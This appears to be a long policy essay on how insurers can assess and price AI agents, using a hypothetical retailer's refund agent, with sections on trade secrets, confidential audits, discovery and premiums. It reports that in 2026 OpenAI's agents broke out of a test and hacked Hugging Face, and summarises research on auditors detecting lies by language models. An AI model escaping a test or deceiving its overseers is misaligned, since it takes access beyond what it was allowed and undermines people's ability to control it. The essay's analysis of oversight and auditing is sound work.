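A verifier's approval would be of limited use to an insurer even if the verifier did its job well. Under the bill, protection against catastrophe is acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a very useful model could pass despite a fairly high risk. An insurer pays for the harm and gets none of the benefits, so it needs to know how large the risk is, apart from the benefits.

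The bill would give verifiers far better access to developers' records than any insurer could negotiate today, but the verifiers would have no money at stake. Weil suggests amending the bill to connect verification with insurance. An insurer would then have both the records and a financial reason to read them carefully. It would also hold some of the developer's most sensitive information, so the amendment would need rules on how insurers must protect it.

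Even an amended bill would do little for the retailer if it covered only catastrophes. The retailer's insurer would still have to send questions through Vendor A to learn how often Developer B's model misapplies a returns policy, and perhaps refuse to cover the model's failures until it got an answer.

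## Protecting trade secrets and security information

Developer B might refuse to answer the insurer's questions because the answers would expose trade secrets or help attackers. The retailer has the same concern about its own answers. Both concerns are reasonable, because many people may read an insurance application, and the answers most useful to an underwriter can also help a rival or a fraudster.

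### Who might read the application

Suppose the retailer's broker approaches six insurers, and each consults one outside specialist and two reinsurers. Counting the broker, 25 firms could then hold the retailer's answers, and some of them probably work for its competitors too. These figures are illustrative, but reinsurers have a large stake in new kinds of cover. Trout and colleagues report that in cyber insurance, insurers pass half of their premiums on to reinsurers. If Developer B's answers were included in the applications of 10,000 business customers, those answers would hardly be secret.

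A fraudster could also learn from the retailer's application that nobody reviews refunds of up to $500 by email, that the duty manager gets an alert if hourly refunds rise 30% above normal, and that no one at the retailer can stop payments overnight. The agent pays about 68 refunds an hour on average. A gang with enough real orders could therefore claim 20 false refunds an hour, worth up to $10,000, without setting off an alert. The gang would have learned nothing from the vague answers. An insurer that stored 300 such applications would be an attractive target for hackers.

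Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) describes fears at Anthropic and OpenAI that outside evaluators working on their premises would take proprietary information to rivals. The two companies have discussed having employees watch the evaluators and barring any evaluator from working at two developers at once. Insurers could hardly accept the second restriction, because they limit their accumulation risk by insuring users of several developers' models.

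But developers can't withhold everything they consider secret. A Reuters source familiar with past dealings with the developers said that the intellectual property they consider crucial can overlap with what an outsider needs to judge a model's risk.

### What the law protects

Under the U.S. Code (2021), almost any kind of business or technical information can be a trade secret if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because others don't know it. The Ninth Circuit's *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined*, a model jury instruction, adds that those others must be able to profit from disclosing or using the information.

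The EU's definition is very similar. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2016/943* (2016) defines a trade secret as information that people in the field don't generally know and can't easily get, that has commercial value because it is secret, and that its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. According to WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, this wording comes from TRIPS, an international trade agreement. Britain adopted the same definition before it left the EU.

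Developer B's method for making its model ignore a fraudster's hidden instructions would easily qualify as a trade secret. An error rate is a less clear case. A rival couldn't build a better refund agent by knowing that this one made four serious errors in 10,000 conversations, though it could use the figure in its advertising.

Neither definition demands complete secrecy. A company can normally show a trade secret to an insurer that has promised to keep it confidential, but may lose protection if it shares the secret without that promise. The law firm Winston & Strawn points out that the EU directive doesn't list the steps a company must take to keep information secret. Sensible steps would be to label each document as confidential, record who receives it and forbid recipients to pass it on without permission.

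The labels matter most for firms late in the chain. According to a Council of the EU note on the draft directive, member states wanted to hold anyone who broke a duty of confidence responsible, even without intent or gross negligence. They thought the law should in principle also require knowledge if someone had received the secret passively. A reinsurer that gets an unlabelled spreadsheet could more easily argue that it didn't know. Even if a court awards damages for a leak, it can't make the information secret again.

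### What the insurer needs to see

The retailer can't leak the most sensitive material, which is the training data and the weights (the numbers that determine how the model responds). *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) explains that a company using someone else's model typically has neither. The insurer also rarely needs them.

| Information | Danger if it leaks | What the insurer needs |
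|---|---|---|
| Failure rates and incident counts | Bad publicity | The figures themselves, and how the company got them |
| Safeguard designs | Attackers avoid the safeguards, or rivals copy them | Usually a finding: what each safeguard limits, and how well it worked in tests |
| Red-team transcripts | Attackers repeat whatever still works | A finding: the worst result, the testers' time and access, and whether the repair held |
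| Training data | Rivals copy it, or personal data gets out | Usually nothing; for copyright cover, a finding about the developer's right to use it |
| Model weights | Anyone can run the model without the developer's safeguards | Proof of which version the testers used |

Trout and colleagues argue that AI failure rates are less sensitive than data on cyber incidents, because they neither help attackers nor identify anyone. This is true of most failure rates. The main exception is the success rate of a particular attack, which a fraudster could use to decide what to try first.

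It helps to ask whether each safeguard would still work if an attacker knew about it. Cryptographers have judged codes this way since the nineteenth century. The retailer's payment limits pass this test, so the retailer can describe them in full. The 30% alert works much less well once a fraudster knows the threshold, so the retailer could instead give the insurer a test result, such as that staff noticed a simulated surge of false refunds after 25 minutes and $4,000 of losses (an illustrative figure).

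For most red teaming, it is also enough to disclose the finding. An insurer learns a great deal from being told that testers posing as store managers got refunds for orders that didn't exist. The exact messages would mainly help someone who wanted to repeat the attack. A specialist might still want to read a few transcripts to judge how skilled the testers were.

Some model weights are already public. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) lists Llama 4, Qwen and DeepSeek as models whose makers have released at least some of these details, while other companies have become more secretive to stay ahead of competitors. If the retailer's agent ran on a downloadable model, the insurer could hire someone to test the model without asking permission.

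An underwriter with access to the model's weights would still lack the developer's internal test results. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls these results, along with source code and training data, "outside-the-box" information because they concern the model but are not part of it. Access to such information is currently very limited and at the developer's discretion. An underwriter would normally learn more from the test results than from the weights.

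### When more testing can replace a look inside

An assessor who only sends messages to a model and reads the replies learns few of the developer's secrets, but may also miss something. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) measured how much such an assessor might miss. The study trained small AI programs to act as auditors and varied their size, how many of a model's answers they saw, and how much of the model's internal calculation they saw.

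In one task, the auditor estimated, on a scale from 0 to 1, the average difference in how a model treated two groups of people. Raising the number of answers from 4 to 100 cut the larger auditors' error by 0.04 to 0.10, while looking inside the model cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The retailer's error rate is also an average over many answers, so an insurer should gain more from a larger sample of conversations than from access to Developer B's model.

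Outside testing did badly in another task, where the developer tampered with the evidence by sometimes replacing the model's answer to a question with its answer to a different one. Auditors that saw only the final yes-or-no answers could do no better than guess, however many they saw. They did better when they could also see the model's internal calculations. The models in both tasks were tiny, with five inputs each, so the result is only suggestive. But a vendor that secretly sent test conversations to a better model might be just as hard to catch from outside.

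The researchers also tried to detect lies by four large language models. They scored the auditors from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect detection.

| What the auditor saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| 3,000 replies, with no view inside the model | 0.90 |
| 100 replies, with a view of one internal layer | 0.92 |
| 3,000 replies, with a view of one internal layer | 0.98 |

More replies could therefore make up for much, but not all, of the missing access. Even with the most replies and full access, the auditors' scores fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lies they had not trained on. A developer could reveal many of its secrets and the insurer might still not get a reliable lie detector.

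### Ways to disclose in confidence

| Method | Cost | What it protects | What the insurer takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality agreement | Low | The right to sue a recipient that leaks | That the documents are true and complete |
| Reading room | Days of experts' time | The documents, since no copies leave | That the room holds everything relevant |
| Assessor who reports only results | High, unless insurers share it | The transcripts, designs and internal records | The assessor's skill and independence |
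| Certificate with a summary | Low for each extra reader | Nearly everything | The assessor, and that the standard fits this use |
| Cryptographic proof | High at first, low to repeat | The weights, and the test questions if necessary | The chip maker, and the quality of the test |

A confidentiality agreement is enough to protect error rates and most of what the retailer knows. It doesn't stop hackers, and a court can usually order disclosure despite it.

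In a reading room, the developer keeps the documents on its premises and the insurer's expert visits to read them. Illinois will let developers impose similar terms on their auditors. In 2026, OpenAI accepted an inspection on its premises after its AI agents broke out of a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI by three outside researchers.

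According to Goyal and colleagues, the investigators had to keep to seven questions agreed beforehand, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI redact anything non-public from their report. But they stated at the top of the report that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. An insurer should ask any assessor for such a statement, because without one it can't tell whether a redaction hides a supplier's name or the worst finding. The statement is easy to provide and reveals no secrets.

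An assessor can also visit the deployer in the insurer's place and report only the results. Insurers have long priced risks using expert findings. Trout and colleagues note that nuclear insurers vary premiums by up to about 40% based on engineers' safety reports. Whether AI assessors deserve the same confidence depends on their competence and on who pays them.

Software companies already pair full security reports with summaries. For a SOC 2 report, a company hires an accounting firm to examine its security controls. The fuller version covers a period of months and describes the controls, the accountants' tests and any failures they found. The company normally shows it only to customers and others who promise confidentiality. A SOC 3 report gives the accountants' opinion without the detailed tests, so the company can publish it. Vendor A may well have both, though neither would show how often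 its agent misapplies a returns policy. An AI assessor could still copy the arrangement by giving insurers a full report and publishing a summary.

Cryptographic proof is the newest method. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes running a safety benchmark inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer that even the machine's operating system can't read. Developer B would load its model and the test there. The computer would calculate a fingerprint of the weights, a short code that would change if anyone altered them, and then run the test. It would sign a record of the software it loaded, the fingerprint and the score. The insurer could check the signature without seeing the weights.

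The insurer also has to know that the retailer's customers are using the same model that was tested. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes signatures that tie each answer to the model's fingerprint, the input and the model's fixed instructions. If Vendor A signed its answers to customers this way, it could not pass a test with one model and serve customers with another without being noticed.

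The insurer then has to trust the company that made the chip, because the strength of the evidence depends partly on that company, as *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) acknowledges. *Attestable Audit* (2026) cites TEE.Fail, an attack that breaks these protected areas by tapping the connection between the processor and its memory. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which the developer can easily get if it owns the computers. A valid signature also proves only that someone ran the test, not that the test was good. Nor do signatures stop a developer from reporting only its best run, unless the system counts the runs.

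The retailer could use fingerprints much more cheaply by leaving its full red-team report with an independent custodian and giving the insurer only a summary and the report's fingerprint. If the retailer and insurer later disagreed about what the testers had found, the custodian would produce the report and the insurer would check that its fingerprint matched. The insurer would then have proof of the report's contents without storing a list of weaknesses for years.

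### Whether plaintiffs should see the application

A customer suing the retailer over a wrongly refused refund would want to see the retailer's insurance application. If the retailer had already told its insurer that the agent often refused valid claims, it would struggle to convince a court that it didn't know about the problem.

In American federal courts, a defendant must hand over its liability insurance policy early in the case without being asked. The rule's official notes exclude the insurance application from this duty, though a plaintiff can request it and a judge can order the defendant to produce it. In a case about pollution on Amtrak's property, Mann, a federal magistrate judge, had to consider whether the automatic duty also required Amtrak's insurers to hand over their reinsurance agreements.

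Application papers can also be disclosed in disputes about cover. Noll and Jacobs (2017) argue in *The Relevance Of Underwriting Files In Insurance Disputes* that an underwriter's file is highly relevant to what a policy means, so the insurer should have to produce it. In a case described in a New York Courts document, a plaintiff demanded Lloyd's underwriting file, including the application, to show whom the policy covered. If an insurer accuses its customer of making a false statement, the file may also show whether the insurer relied on that statement. A Florida federal court accepted this reasoning, according to the lawyers' blog Property Insurance Coverage Law.

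Judges do limit what insurers must disclose in lawsuits. In a case excerpted in vLex's *§ 12.9 Underwriting*, the insurer agreed to produce the file on the customer's own policies, but the court refused to make it explain its general underwriting processes. The retailer has more reason to worry about requests for information about other policyholders, which *A Young Lawyer's Guide to Navigating Discovery* (DeField and Perez, 2020) lists among customers' typical requests to insurers. Whether customers get this information depends on where they sue, so the retailer's answers could come up in a lawsuit between its insurer and a competitor.

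Trade secrets alone don't justify keeping such papers from plaintiffs. As Noll and Jacobs point out, courts can protect proprietary information and still disclose it to the other side. A judge can, for example, allow only the lawyers and their experts to read a document. This keeps the document from rivals and fraudsters, but the plaintiff's lawyers can still use it to argue their case against the company.

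Supporters of a legal shield argue that if anything Developer B tells an insurer could help someone sue it, its lawyers will advise it to say as little as possible. They can point to aviation, where NASA's reporting system collects voluntary safety reports and protects the privacy of the people who send them. Trout and colleagues consider such systems highly effective. Anonymity would be harder to achieve in AI, because there are few large developers and a detailed report might easily identify one of them.

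The argument against a shield is that victims would lose some of their best evidence. A customer can't see the retailer's test results, and the insurance application may be the only document that shows the board knew of a fault. A shield would also tempt companies to record damaging facts only in insurance papers, much as some use lawyers to keep breach reports private. Trout and colleagues want governments to change court discovery rules, but their aim is for companies to learn from incidents instead of hiding or destroying the evidence.

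The case for a shield is weak for the retailer. In Britain it must already disclose material facts or risk losing its cover, so it has a strong reason to be candid even without a shield. The case is better for Developer B, which has no duty to disclose anything to the retailer's insurer and can decline to answer. A reasonable compromise would shield only what a developer writes voluntarily for an insurer. The developer would have to keep its original test results, logs and complaints, and plaintiffs could still obtain them. Developers would be less candid under this rule than under a complete shield, because a plaintiff could still find a bad test result. But a complete shield would give the insurer better information while depriving customers of evidence for their claims.

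Any shield would also need an exception for disputes between an insurer and its customer. Otherwise the insurer could not prove that an application was false, and the customer could not prove that it had disclosed the fault.

### When a refusal is reasonable

Developer B is right to refuse to hand over its weights, because an underwriter has no use for them and a thief could use them to copy the whole product. Vendor A is right to withhold other customers' confidential information, and the retailer should remove personal data from any transcripts it shows. A government may have good reason to keep its security tests secret, such as tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Trout and colleagues suggest that governments give insurers summary scores from classified tests instead.

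Secrecy is a poor reason to withhold an error rate, a count of incidents or the date of the last update. If Developer B calls its failure rate in long conversations a trade secret, the insurer can offer to sign a confidentiality agreement. If Developer B still refuses, the insurer may reasonably suspect that the rate is high.

The hardest case is an attack that still works. The retailer shouldn't circulate instructions for the attack, but it has to disclose the weakness because the UK duty of fair presentation has no general exception for secrets. It could tell the insurer that outsiders can obtain false refunds of up to $500 each, that Vendor A expects to repair the fault by a certain date, and that an assessor has seen the details. That is probably enough to alert a prudent insurer, which could question the assessor or exclude such losses until the fault is repaired.

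Once Vendor A has repaired the fault, the retailer has much less reason to withhold the transcript. Developer B may want the retailer to wait longer, because the same messages might still work on other vendors' agents that use B's model.

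## How an insurer checks the disclosure and sets a price

Suppose the retailer gives the underwriter its records, a page on its latest test and an assessor's summary of any attack that still works. The underwriter must decide how much of this to believe and what to charge, and few underwriters have had much practice at either.

### What underwriters know about their customers' AI

In 2025 the Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers in the Lloyd's market, surveyed its members about AI losses. Trout and colleagues used this survey when they reported that nearly half of respondents thought policyholders managed AI risk adequately, but the full results show more confidence than that. In 45% of responses, members thought policyholders' precautions reduced the risk to an acceptable level in most cases. In another 37%, they thought the precautions were enough to reduce the risk of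 a severe loss. In the remaining 18%, they considered the precautions inadequate.

This confidence rested on little evidence. Many members complained that the questions were hard to answer, because insurers collect little data on how customers use AI and have few claims to learn from. The association received 144 responses about 65 imagined losses, and only four of those losses got enough responses to analyse. One was bad advice from a professional firm's AI, which got at most 19 responses. Of the underwriters who responded, 89% called the firms' precautions adequate, but a third didn't know whether the firms tested their AI properly, so some must have approved of the precautions without knowing about the testing.

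Insurers can't see which models their customers use, or whether the safeguards customers describe exist. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats this as the main obstacle to insuring AI.

Underwriters may learn something from their own firms' use of AI. *AI adoption more than doubles across the Lloyd's market in 12 months* (Lloyd's Market Association, April 2026) reported that 93% of the 39 firms surveyed were building rules to govern their use of AI. But using AI to summarise documents does not teach an underwriter how to test an agent that pays refunds.

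### Where insurers can get expertise

An insurer could hire its own AI specialists, much as nuclear insurers employ engineers, but Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that many insurers will have the necessary experts on staff. An insurer with only a few AI policies would struggle to justify the salaries.

The insurer could instead hire outside testers. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 500 UK firms offer AI assurance, which means checking other people's AI systems. Few if any are accredited by the national body that vets such firms, so an underwriter who receives a test report may first have to find out whether the testers were competent.

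A third option is to let a specialist firm do the underwriting. Armilla continually assesses AI systems and also insures them as a coverholder, a firm that Lloyd's insurers authorise to issue policies on their behalf. According to the website AgentInsured, this lets the firm that examined a system decide whether to insure it, while Lloyd's insurers supply the capital. The website says each organisation can get $25 million or more of cover through Armilla, compared with $9.25 million through Testudo.

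### Insuring a promised level of performance

Munich Re's aiSure, which backs vendors' performance guarantees, avoids some of the difficulty by insuring something easier to measure. According to Leung and colleagues, the main risk it covers is model drift.

Suppose Vendor A promises a retailer that its refund agent will make no more than ten serious errors in a yearly check of 10,000 conversations. If the agent makes more, Vendor A owes the retailer $50,000, which an insurer pays. The retailer's own test found four errors in 10,000 conversations, a rate of 0.04%. If that is the true rate, the agent has about a 0.3% chance of failing the check, and the insurer's expected payment is about $140. But the test could not rule out a rate of 0.102%. At that rate, the agent would have a 44% chance of failing, and the expected payment would be about $22,000.

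An insurer would therefore want a much larger test before backing this promise. It would also have good reason to test carefully, because it pays if the assessment is too generous. However, the guarantee would not cover the legal costs if a customer sued the retailer over a refused refund. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI*, accept that insurers can price narrow guarantees like this one for well-established uses of AI, but they don't think insurers can do so for AI liability in general.

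### What a certificate shows

AIUC ties its insurance to AIUC-1, a standard it wrote for AI agents used in business. To get a certificate, a company must pass an audit of its safeguards and practices, and its agent must reach set scores in tests run by outside evaluators. Every quarter, the evaluators repeat the tests and AIUC revises the standard.

Trout and colleagues compare AIUC-1 with three other sets of rules, using hallucination as an example. The three are ISO 42001, from the International Organization for Standardization (unrelated to the ISO that drafts American policy forms); the AI Risk Management Framework, from NIST, a US government standards agency; and STAR for AI, from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group.

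| Rules | What they require about hallucination | Certificate? | Revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 42001 | Nothing specific, but the company must define and document how it checks its systems | Yes | Probably every five years |
| NIST framework | Nothing, though it recommends ways to measure and reduce it | No | Every few years |
| STAR for AI | Only a general check for invalid outputs | Yes | Unknown |
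| AIUC-1 | Particular safeguards, such as filters that check answers against sources, and a pass in outside tests | Yes | Quarterly |

AIUC-1 looks the most useful to an underwriter, but AIUC staff helped to write the comparison. According to the report's disclaimer, three of its authors work for AIUC, though its author list shows four. Others work for the insurers QBE and Generali and the brokers Aon and Tysers, which would also benefit from a larger AI insurance market. Trout and colleagues took their descriptions from the published standards, so readers can check them, and they admit that AIUC-1 is rigid, burdensome and subject to frequent change. But they also chose which features to compare, and AIUC-1 was built around two of them, frequent revision and compulsory testing.

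A certificate would show the retailer's insurer that Vendor A's agent had reached the required scores. The insurer would still need the scores, because an agent that barely passes gets the same certificate as one that passes easily. It would also need to know how the agent handles this retailer's returns policy, which a standard test may not cover.

AIUC-1 has no controls for the companies that supply the underlying models. Vendor A could apparently earn the certificate without getting any documents from Developer B, so the standard gives developers little reason to disclose anything.

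### Who pays the assessor

A company that wants a certificate normally pays for the audit, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. Weil makes this objection to letting AI developers choose their own verifiers, and it applies equally to Vendor A. Trout and colleagues think insurers can correct the problem, because an insurer that relies on a lenient auditor will pay more claims.

Relying on an audit works less well if the firm that relies on it doesn't pay the claims. A managing general agent or coverholder usually earns a commission on each premium, while the insurers behind it carry the losses. If it also assesses the applicant, it gains immediately from a favourable assessment and may suffer only years later, when the insurers notice the claims and withdraw its authority to write policies. The insurers can reduce the temptation to approve too readily by paying part of the commission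 only if claims stay low.

AIUC has a further conflict because it sells both the certificate and the insurance. If certified agents caused as many claims as uncertified ones, AIUC would hurt both businesses by publishing that result. Insurers that supply the capital should therefore see the claims data themselves.

### A price for the refund agent

Trout and colleagues propose a formula for the premium. The insurer multiplies the cost of a typical loss by its probability and by the amount the customer uses its AI. It adjusts the result for the system's features, the customer's industry and accumulation risk, and then adds its own margin.

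The retailer's test result can go into this formula. At an error rate of 0.04%, the agent makes 800 serious errors in two million conversations a year. Suppose 1% of those errors lead to a claim, and each claim costs $15,000, mostly in legal fees. The insurer then expects eight claims a year, costing $120,000. If 30% of the premium covers the insurer's own costs and profit, the other 70% must cover the claims, so it charges $120,000 ÷ 0.7, or about $171,000. The table repeats the calculation for both ends of the test's 95% confidence interval. All the figures are illustrative.

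| Error rate used | Errors a year | Claims a year | Expected losses | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest plausible | 220 | 2.2 | $33,000 | $47,000 |
| Best estimate | 800 | 8 | $120,000 | $171,000 |
| Highest plausible | 2,050 | 20.5 | $307,500 | $439,000 |

The insurer then adjusts the premium, and it could easily count the same safeguard twice. Trout and colleagues want insurers to give discounts for good safeguards. But if the retailer's payment limits were on during the test, the 0.04% already reflects them. A further 25% discount for the same limits would cut the premium to $129,000, which is too low. The insurer should give discounts only for safeguards against losses that the test didn't measure.

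### What more testing is worth

The highest premium in the table is more than nine times the lowest. The retailer could narrow the range by testing another 90,000 conversations. If it found errors at the same rate, 40 in 100,000, the plausible premium would be between $122,000 and $234,000.

How much the retailer saves depends on how its insurer treats uncertainty. A very cautious insurer, which bases its price on the highest plausible error rate, would reduce the premium from $439,000 to $234,000 after the extra testing. If a marker who earns $30 an hour takes two minutes over each conversation, that testing costs $90,000, and the retailer is about $115,000 better off. An insurer that bases its price on the best estimate would charge $171,000 both before and after the test. The retailer would then learn more about how its agent behaves, but would spend $90,000 on testing without reducing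 its premium.

Testing on this scale also becomes expensive if the agent keeps changing. Vendor A updated it eight times last year, and marking 100,000 conversations after every update would cost $800,000. It would make more sense to run one large test a year and a small one after each update.

Testing cannot show what share of errors will become claims. The premium should be $86,000 if the true share is 0.5% instead of 1%, and $343,000 if it is 2%. The retailer can narrow this range much more cheaply by counting the complaints, legal threats and settlements that followed past errors.

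### What the sum leaves out

The calculation covers only mistakes that happen one at a time. Suppose there is also a 2% chance each year that a faulty update wrongly refuses thousands of customers, whose claims cost $2 million in total. That adds $40,000 to the expected losses and $57,000 to the premium. A 5% chance would add $143,000 to the premium. The underwriter can't choose between 2% and 5% from the retailer's test and has to judge the chance from the safeguards instead.

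The sum also leaves out fraud and accumulation risk. For example, a fault in Developer B's model could affect many of the insurer's customers in the same week.

Even if every assumption is correct, the retailer has about a one in nine chance of making 12 or more claims in a year, which would cost the insurer more than the whole premium. An insurer with hundreds of similar customers can absorb that loss, provided their bad years don't coincide.

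### Whether the price will reward safety

An insurer could avoid most of this work by charging every retailer of a certain size $171,000. As long as that was enough on average, it would make money without knowing which retailers were careful.

Schwarcz and Wolff, academics who study insurance and cybersecurity, expect most AI insurers to base prices on a customer's size and industry. Data on AI losses is scarce and soon out of date, and most insurers in a fast-growing market won't want to pay for experts to examine each customer's system. Schwarcz and Wolff think these prices may keep insurers solvent but will give customers no reason to become safer.

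Suppose better checks on updates would halve the refund agent's errors and cost the retailer $60,000 a year. If the insurer prices by error rate, the premium falls by about $86,000, which more than covers the cost of the checks. If it prices by revenue, the premium doesn't change, and the retailer needs another reason to spend the money.

Trout made the opposing case in January 2026, based on research completed before joining AIUC and without its funding. Trout argues that a lack of past claims matters less for AI than it did for nuclear power, because testers can attack a working AI system quite cheaply. Insurers already know the cost of some losses AI can cause, such as a copyright lawsuit. They can also refuse to insure anyone who does not meet a safety standard, which raises safety even if everyone who qualifies pays the same price.

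Trout also expects even a crude premium to discourage excessive risk, but this works only if the premium rises with the activity that creates the risk. If the retailer gave its agent more work, a premium based on the number of conversations would rise, while one based on revenue would not. Under either premium, a careful retailer would pay the same as a careless one whose agent was equally busy.

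### Evidence from discounts, refusals and requirements

Insurers in other fields have charged safer customers less. Trout and colleagues report that American anaesthetists who adopted recommended practices got 15% to 25% off their malpractice premiums. Property insurers also charge less in towns whose fire services score well on a detailed rating schedule. These insurers had learned from long experience which precautions worked, but AI insurers lack that experience.

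The evidence from cyber insurance is mixed on whether better security lowers premiums. Trout and colleagues describe discounts of up to 25% for excellent security as routine, but a maximum discount doesn't show how many customers get it. In Ning's data from a large American broker, security scores had no meaningful effect on premiums.

Trout and colleagues also point to the loss ratio, the share of premiums that an insurer spends on claims. Among the 20 largest American cyber insurance groups, the gap between the quarter of the groups with the lowest loss ratios and the quarter with the highest grew from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, as ransomware spread. They see this as a sign that careful underwriting and help with security reduce claims. But they sorted the groups by loss ratio, so the best quarter would look better than the worst even if luck were the only difference. Each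 quarter contains only about five groups, and an insurer can also lower its loss ratio by charging more.

No insurer appears to have published how much less a customer pays to insure a well-tested or certified AI agent. Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan, of the law firm Slaughter and May, relay a prediction that prices may come to reflect how well companies govern their AI. Snape (2026), in *California’s new AI restrictions raise fresh questions for EPLI*, reports that underwriters of employment practices cover are paying more attention to human oversight and vendor contracts, which may lead to better prices but hasn't visibly done so yet.

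Refusals to insure are easier to find, but most have little to do with safety. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) describes the spread of exclusions like ISO's, which apply to careful and careless companies alike. At launch, Testudo also refused to insure vendors that adapt a developer's model, whatever safeguards they had.

Insurers' requirements are better evidence for Trout's case. AIUC requires an audit and Armilla requires assessments, so at least some applicants have to show how their systems behave before they get cover. Cyber insurers' demand for multi-factor authentication shows that a requirement can spread through a whole market, and Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* predicts something similar for AI. But AI insurers have not yet agreed on an equivalent safeguard.

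Rapid growth in AI insurance would not settle the dispute. Sharkey and Abraham's *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence* predicts that dedicated AI insurance will develop as cyber insurance did, and that worries about whether insurers can cover AI will prove exaggerated. That may well be right, but cyber insurance became a large business while doing little to reward secure customers. *AI Insurance Won't Save You*, from the blog Shostack + Friends, predicts that no customer will ever receive a payout. That seems unlikely, but the possibility is a good reason to ask an AI insurer how many claims it has paid.

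### How competition weakens the checks

Checking an applicant properly costs a lot compared with what an insurer earns from one policy. Suppose four experienced testers spend two weeks attacking the refund agent and each charge $150 an hour, for a total of $48,000. The insurer keeps about $51,000 of the $171,000 premium for its costs and profit, and that also has to cover the broker, staff and claims handling. If five insurers each ran such a test before making an offer, they would together spend $240,000 competing for a $171,000 premium.

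An insurer that skips the test can charge less and offer cover sooner. Schwarcz and Wolff expect brokers and customers to press for light checks, as they did in cyber insurance. But an insurer that skips the test risks attracting the retailers whose agents did badly in other insurers' tests. It may not find out until the claims arrive, and by then its competitors may have dropped their own tests to keep customers.

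The pressure is greatest in a soft market, when many insurers are competing for business and prices fall. Reinsurance News' *Lloyd's warns AI is amplifying evolving cyber risk vectors* reports a 2026 warning from Lloyd's about falling cyber premiums and the need for stricter underwriting. Trout and colleagues want reinsurers to resist the pressure by demanding minimum checks from the insurers they cover. A reinsurer deals with many insurers at once, so it can demand the same checks from all of them, and none would lose customers by complying. But reinsurers also compete with each other, and one that demands less may win the business.

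Having the retailer commission one test and show the results to every insurer would be cheaper, but the retailer would then choose the tester, which brings back the conflict of interest. Insurers could reduce that conflict by publishing a list of testers they trust and having someone other than the retailer pick from it.

Small businesses need a different arrangement. A shop that pays $3,000 a year for AI cover leaves its insurer $900 for costs and profit, which would buy six hours of a tester's time. The insurer will almost certainly price that policy by size and industry, as Schwarcz and Wolff predict. But if 300 such shops use Vendor A's agent, one $48,000 test costs only $160 per shop. The insurer could then base all their prices on the result, and Vendor A would have a reason to improve the agent. The insurer would still have to ask each shop about its settings, such as the largest refund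 the agent can pay without approval.

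## Updating the disclosure, and what happens when it was wrong

Vendor A updated the refund agent eight times last year. At that pace, the release the retailer describes in its application will be in use for about six weeks of a one-year policy. Developer B can also change the model, and the retailer might raise the agent's payment limit before Christmas.

Such changes can quickly make the premium too low. In the earlier example, the insurer expected $120,000 of claims a year and charged $171,000. If an update triples the agent's error rate after three months, expected claims for the year rise to $300,000, but the premium stays the same.

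### What the law requires after the policy begins

In England, the retailer would usually not have to report that update until renewal. The Insurance Act 2015 requires a fair presentation of the risk before the contract begins and again if the two sides change it. A rise in the risk between those points does not affect what the insurer owes. Smith calls this rule well established in *The effect of subsequent increases of risk on contracts of insurance*.

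The rule may have a limit. According to Insurance Law Monthly's *Change in risk*, the insurer stays bound if a change only makes a loss more likely, but its liability ends automatically if the change makes the risk entirely different. A High Court judge found a change of the second kind in *Swiss Re v United India* (2005). Smith doubts that this is a real exception and thinks everything depends on what the policy covers. On either view, the cover continues if a refund agent becomes less accurate, because the agent is still handling refunds. If the retailer used the same agent to approve loans, the insurer could more plausibly argue that it had never insured that use.

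An insurer can change this rule in the policy, but has to word the clause carefully. English courts have mostly read clauses about increased risk very narrowly, according to Insurance Law Monthly's *Policy terms affecting increase of risk*. A judge took a different approach in *Ansari v New India Assurance* (2008), which concerned a fire in a building whose sprinklers were off, although the owner had told the insurer that the building had them. A retailer that switches off its agent's payment limit would be in a similar position.

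German law puts more of the burden on the customer. Under the Insurance Contract Act, a customer who learns that the risk has increased must tell the insurer without undue delay, as CMS's *Insurance law and regulation in Germany* explains. The insurer can then charge more, exclude the added risk or end the contract. A customer who fails to report may lose some or all of its cover, depending on its degree of fault. These rules don't apply to trivial increases in risk.

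The German rule would give the insurer earlier warning of a worse agent. But the retailer often can't tell whether an update has increased the risk until it has tested the new release, and an update may reduce one kind of error while adding another. A contract that lists the changes to report would be easier to follow than either country's general rule.

### Which changes the retailer should report

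If an insurer required notice of "any model update" and 300 retailers each had eight updates a year, it would receive 2,400 notices, or about 46 a week, mostly about changes that made no difference to the risk. The retailer could also break the clause without knowing it, because Developer B may change the model without telling anyone. The clause would not cover an increase in the payment limit from $500 to $5,000, which could make a mistake ten times as expensive.

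Under Weil's proposed scheme for developers, the existing policy would cover ordinary updates that stay within the range of abilities the insurer has already evaluated. For the refund agent, the policy could list the changes that need a report (the thresholds are illustrative).

| Change | Why it matters | When to report it |
|---|---|---|
| The retailer raises or removes the payment limit | Each mistake can cost more | Before the change |
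| The agent gets a new power, such as changing a customer's address | Fraudsters have more to gain | Before the change |
| Staff stop approving refunds that they used to approve | Fewer mistakes get caught | Before the change |
| Vendor A switches to another developer's model | Old test results may not apply, and the insurer's accumulation risk changes | Within seven days of finding out |
| The agent is on course for more than 2.5 million conversations a year | It has more chances to make mistakes | In the next quarterly figures |
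| A test after an update finds four or more serious errors in 2,000 conversations | The new release may be worse | Within two days |

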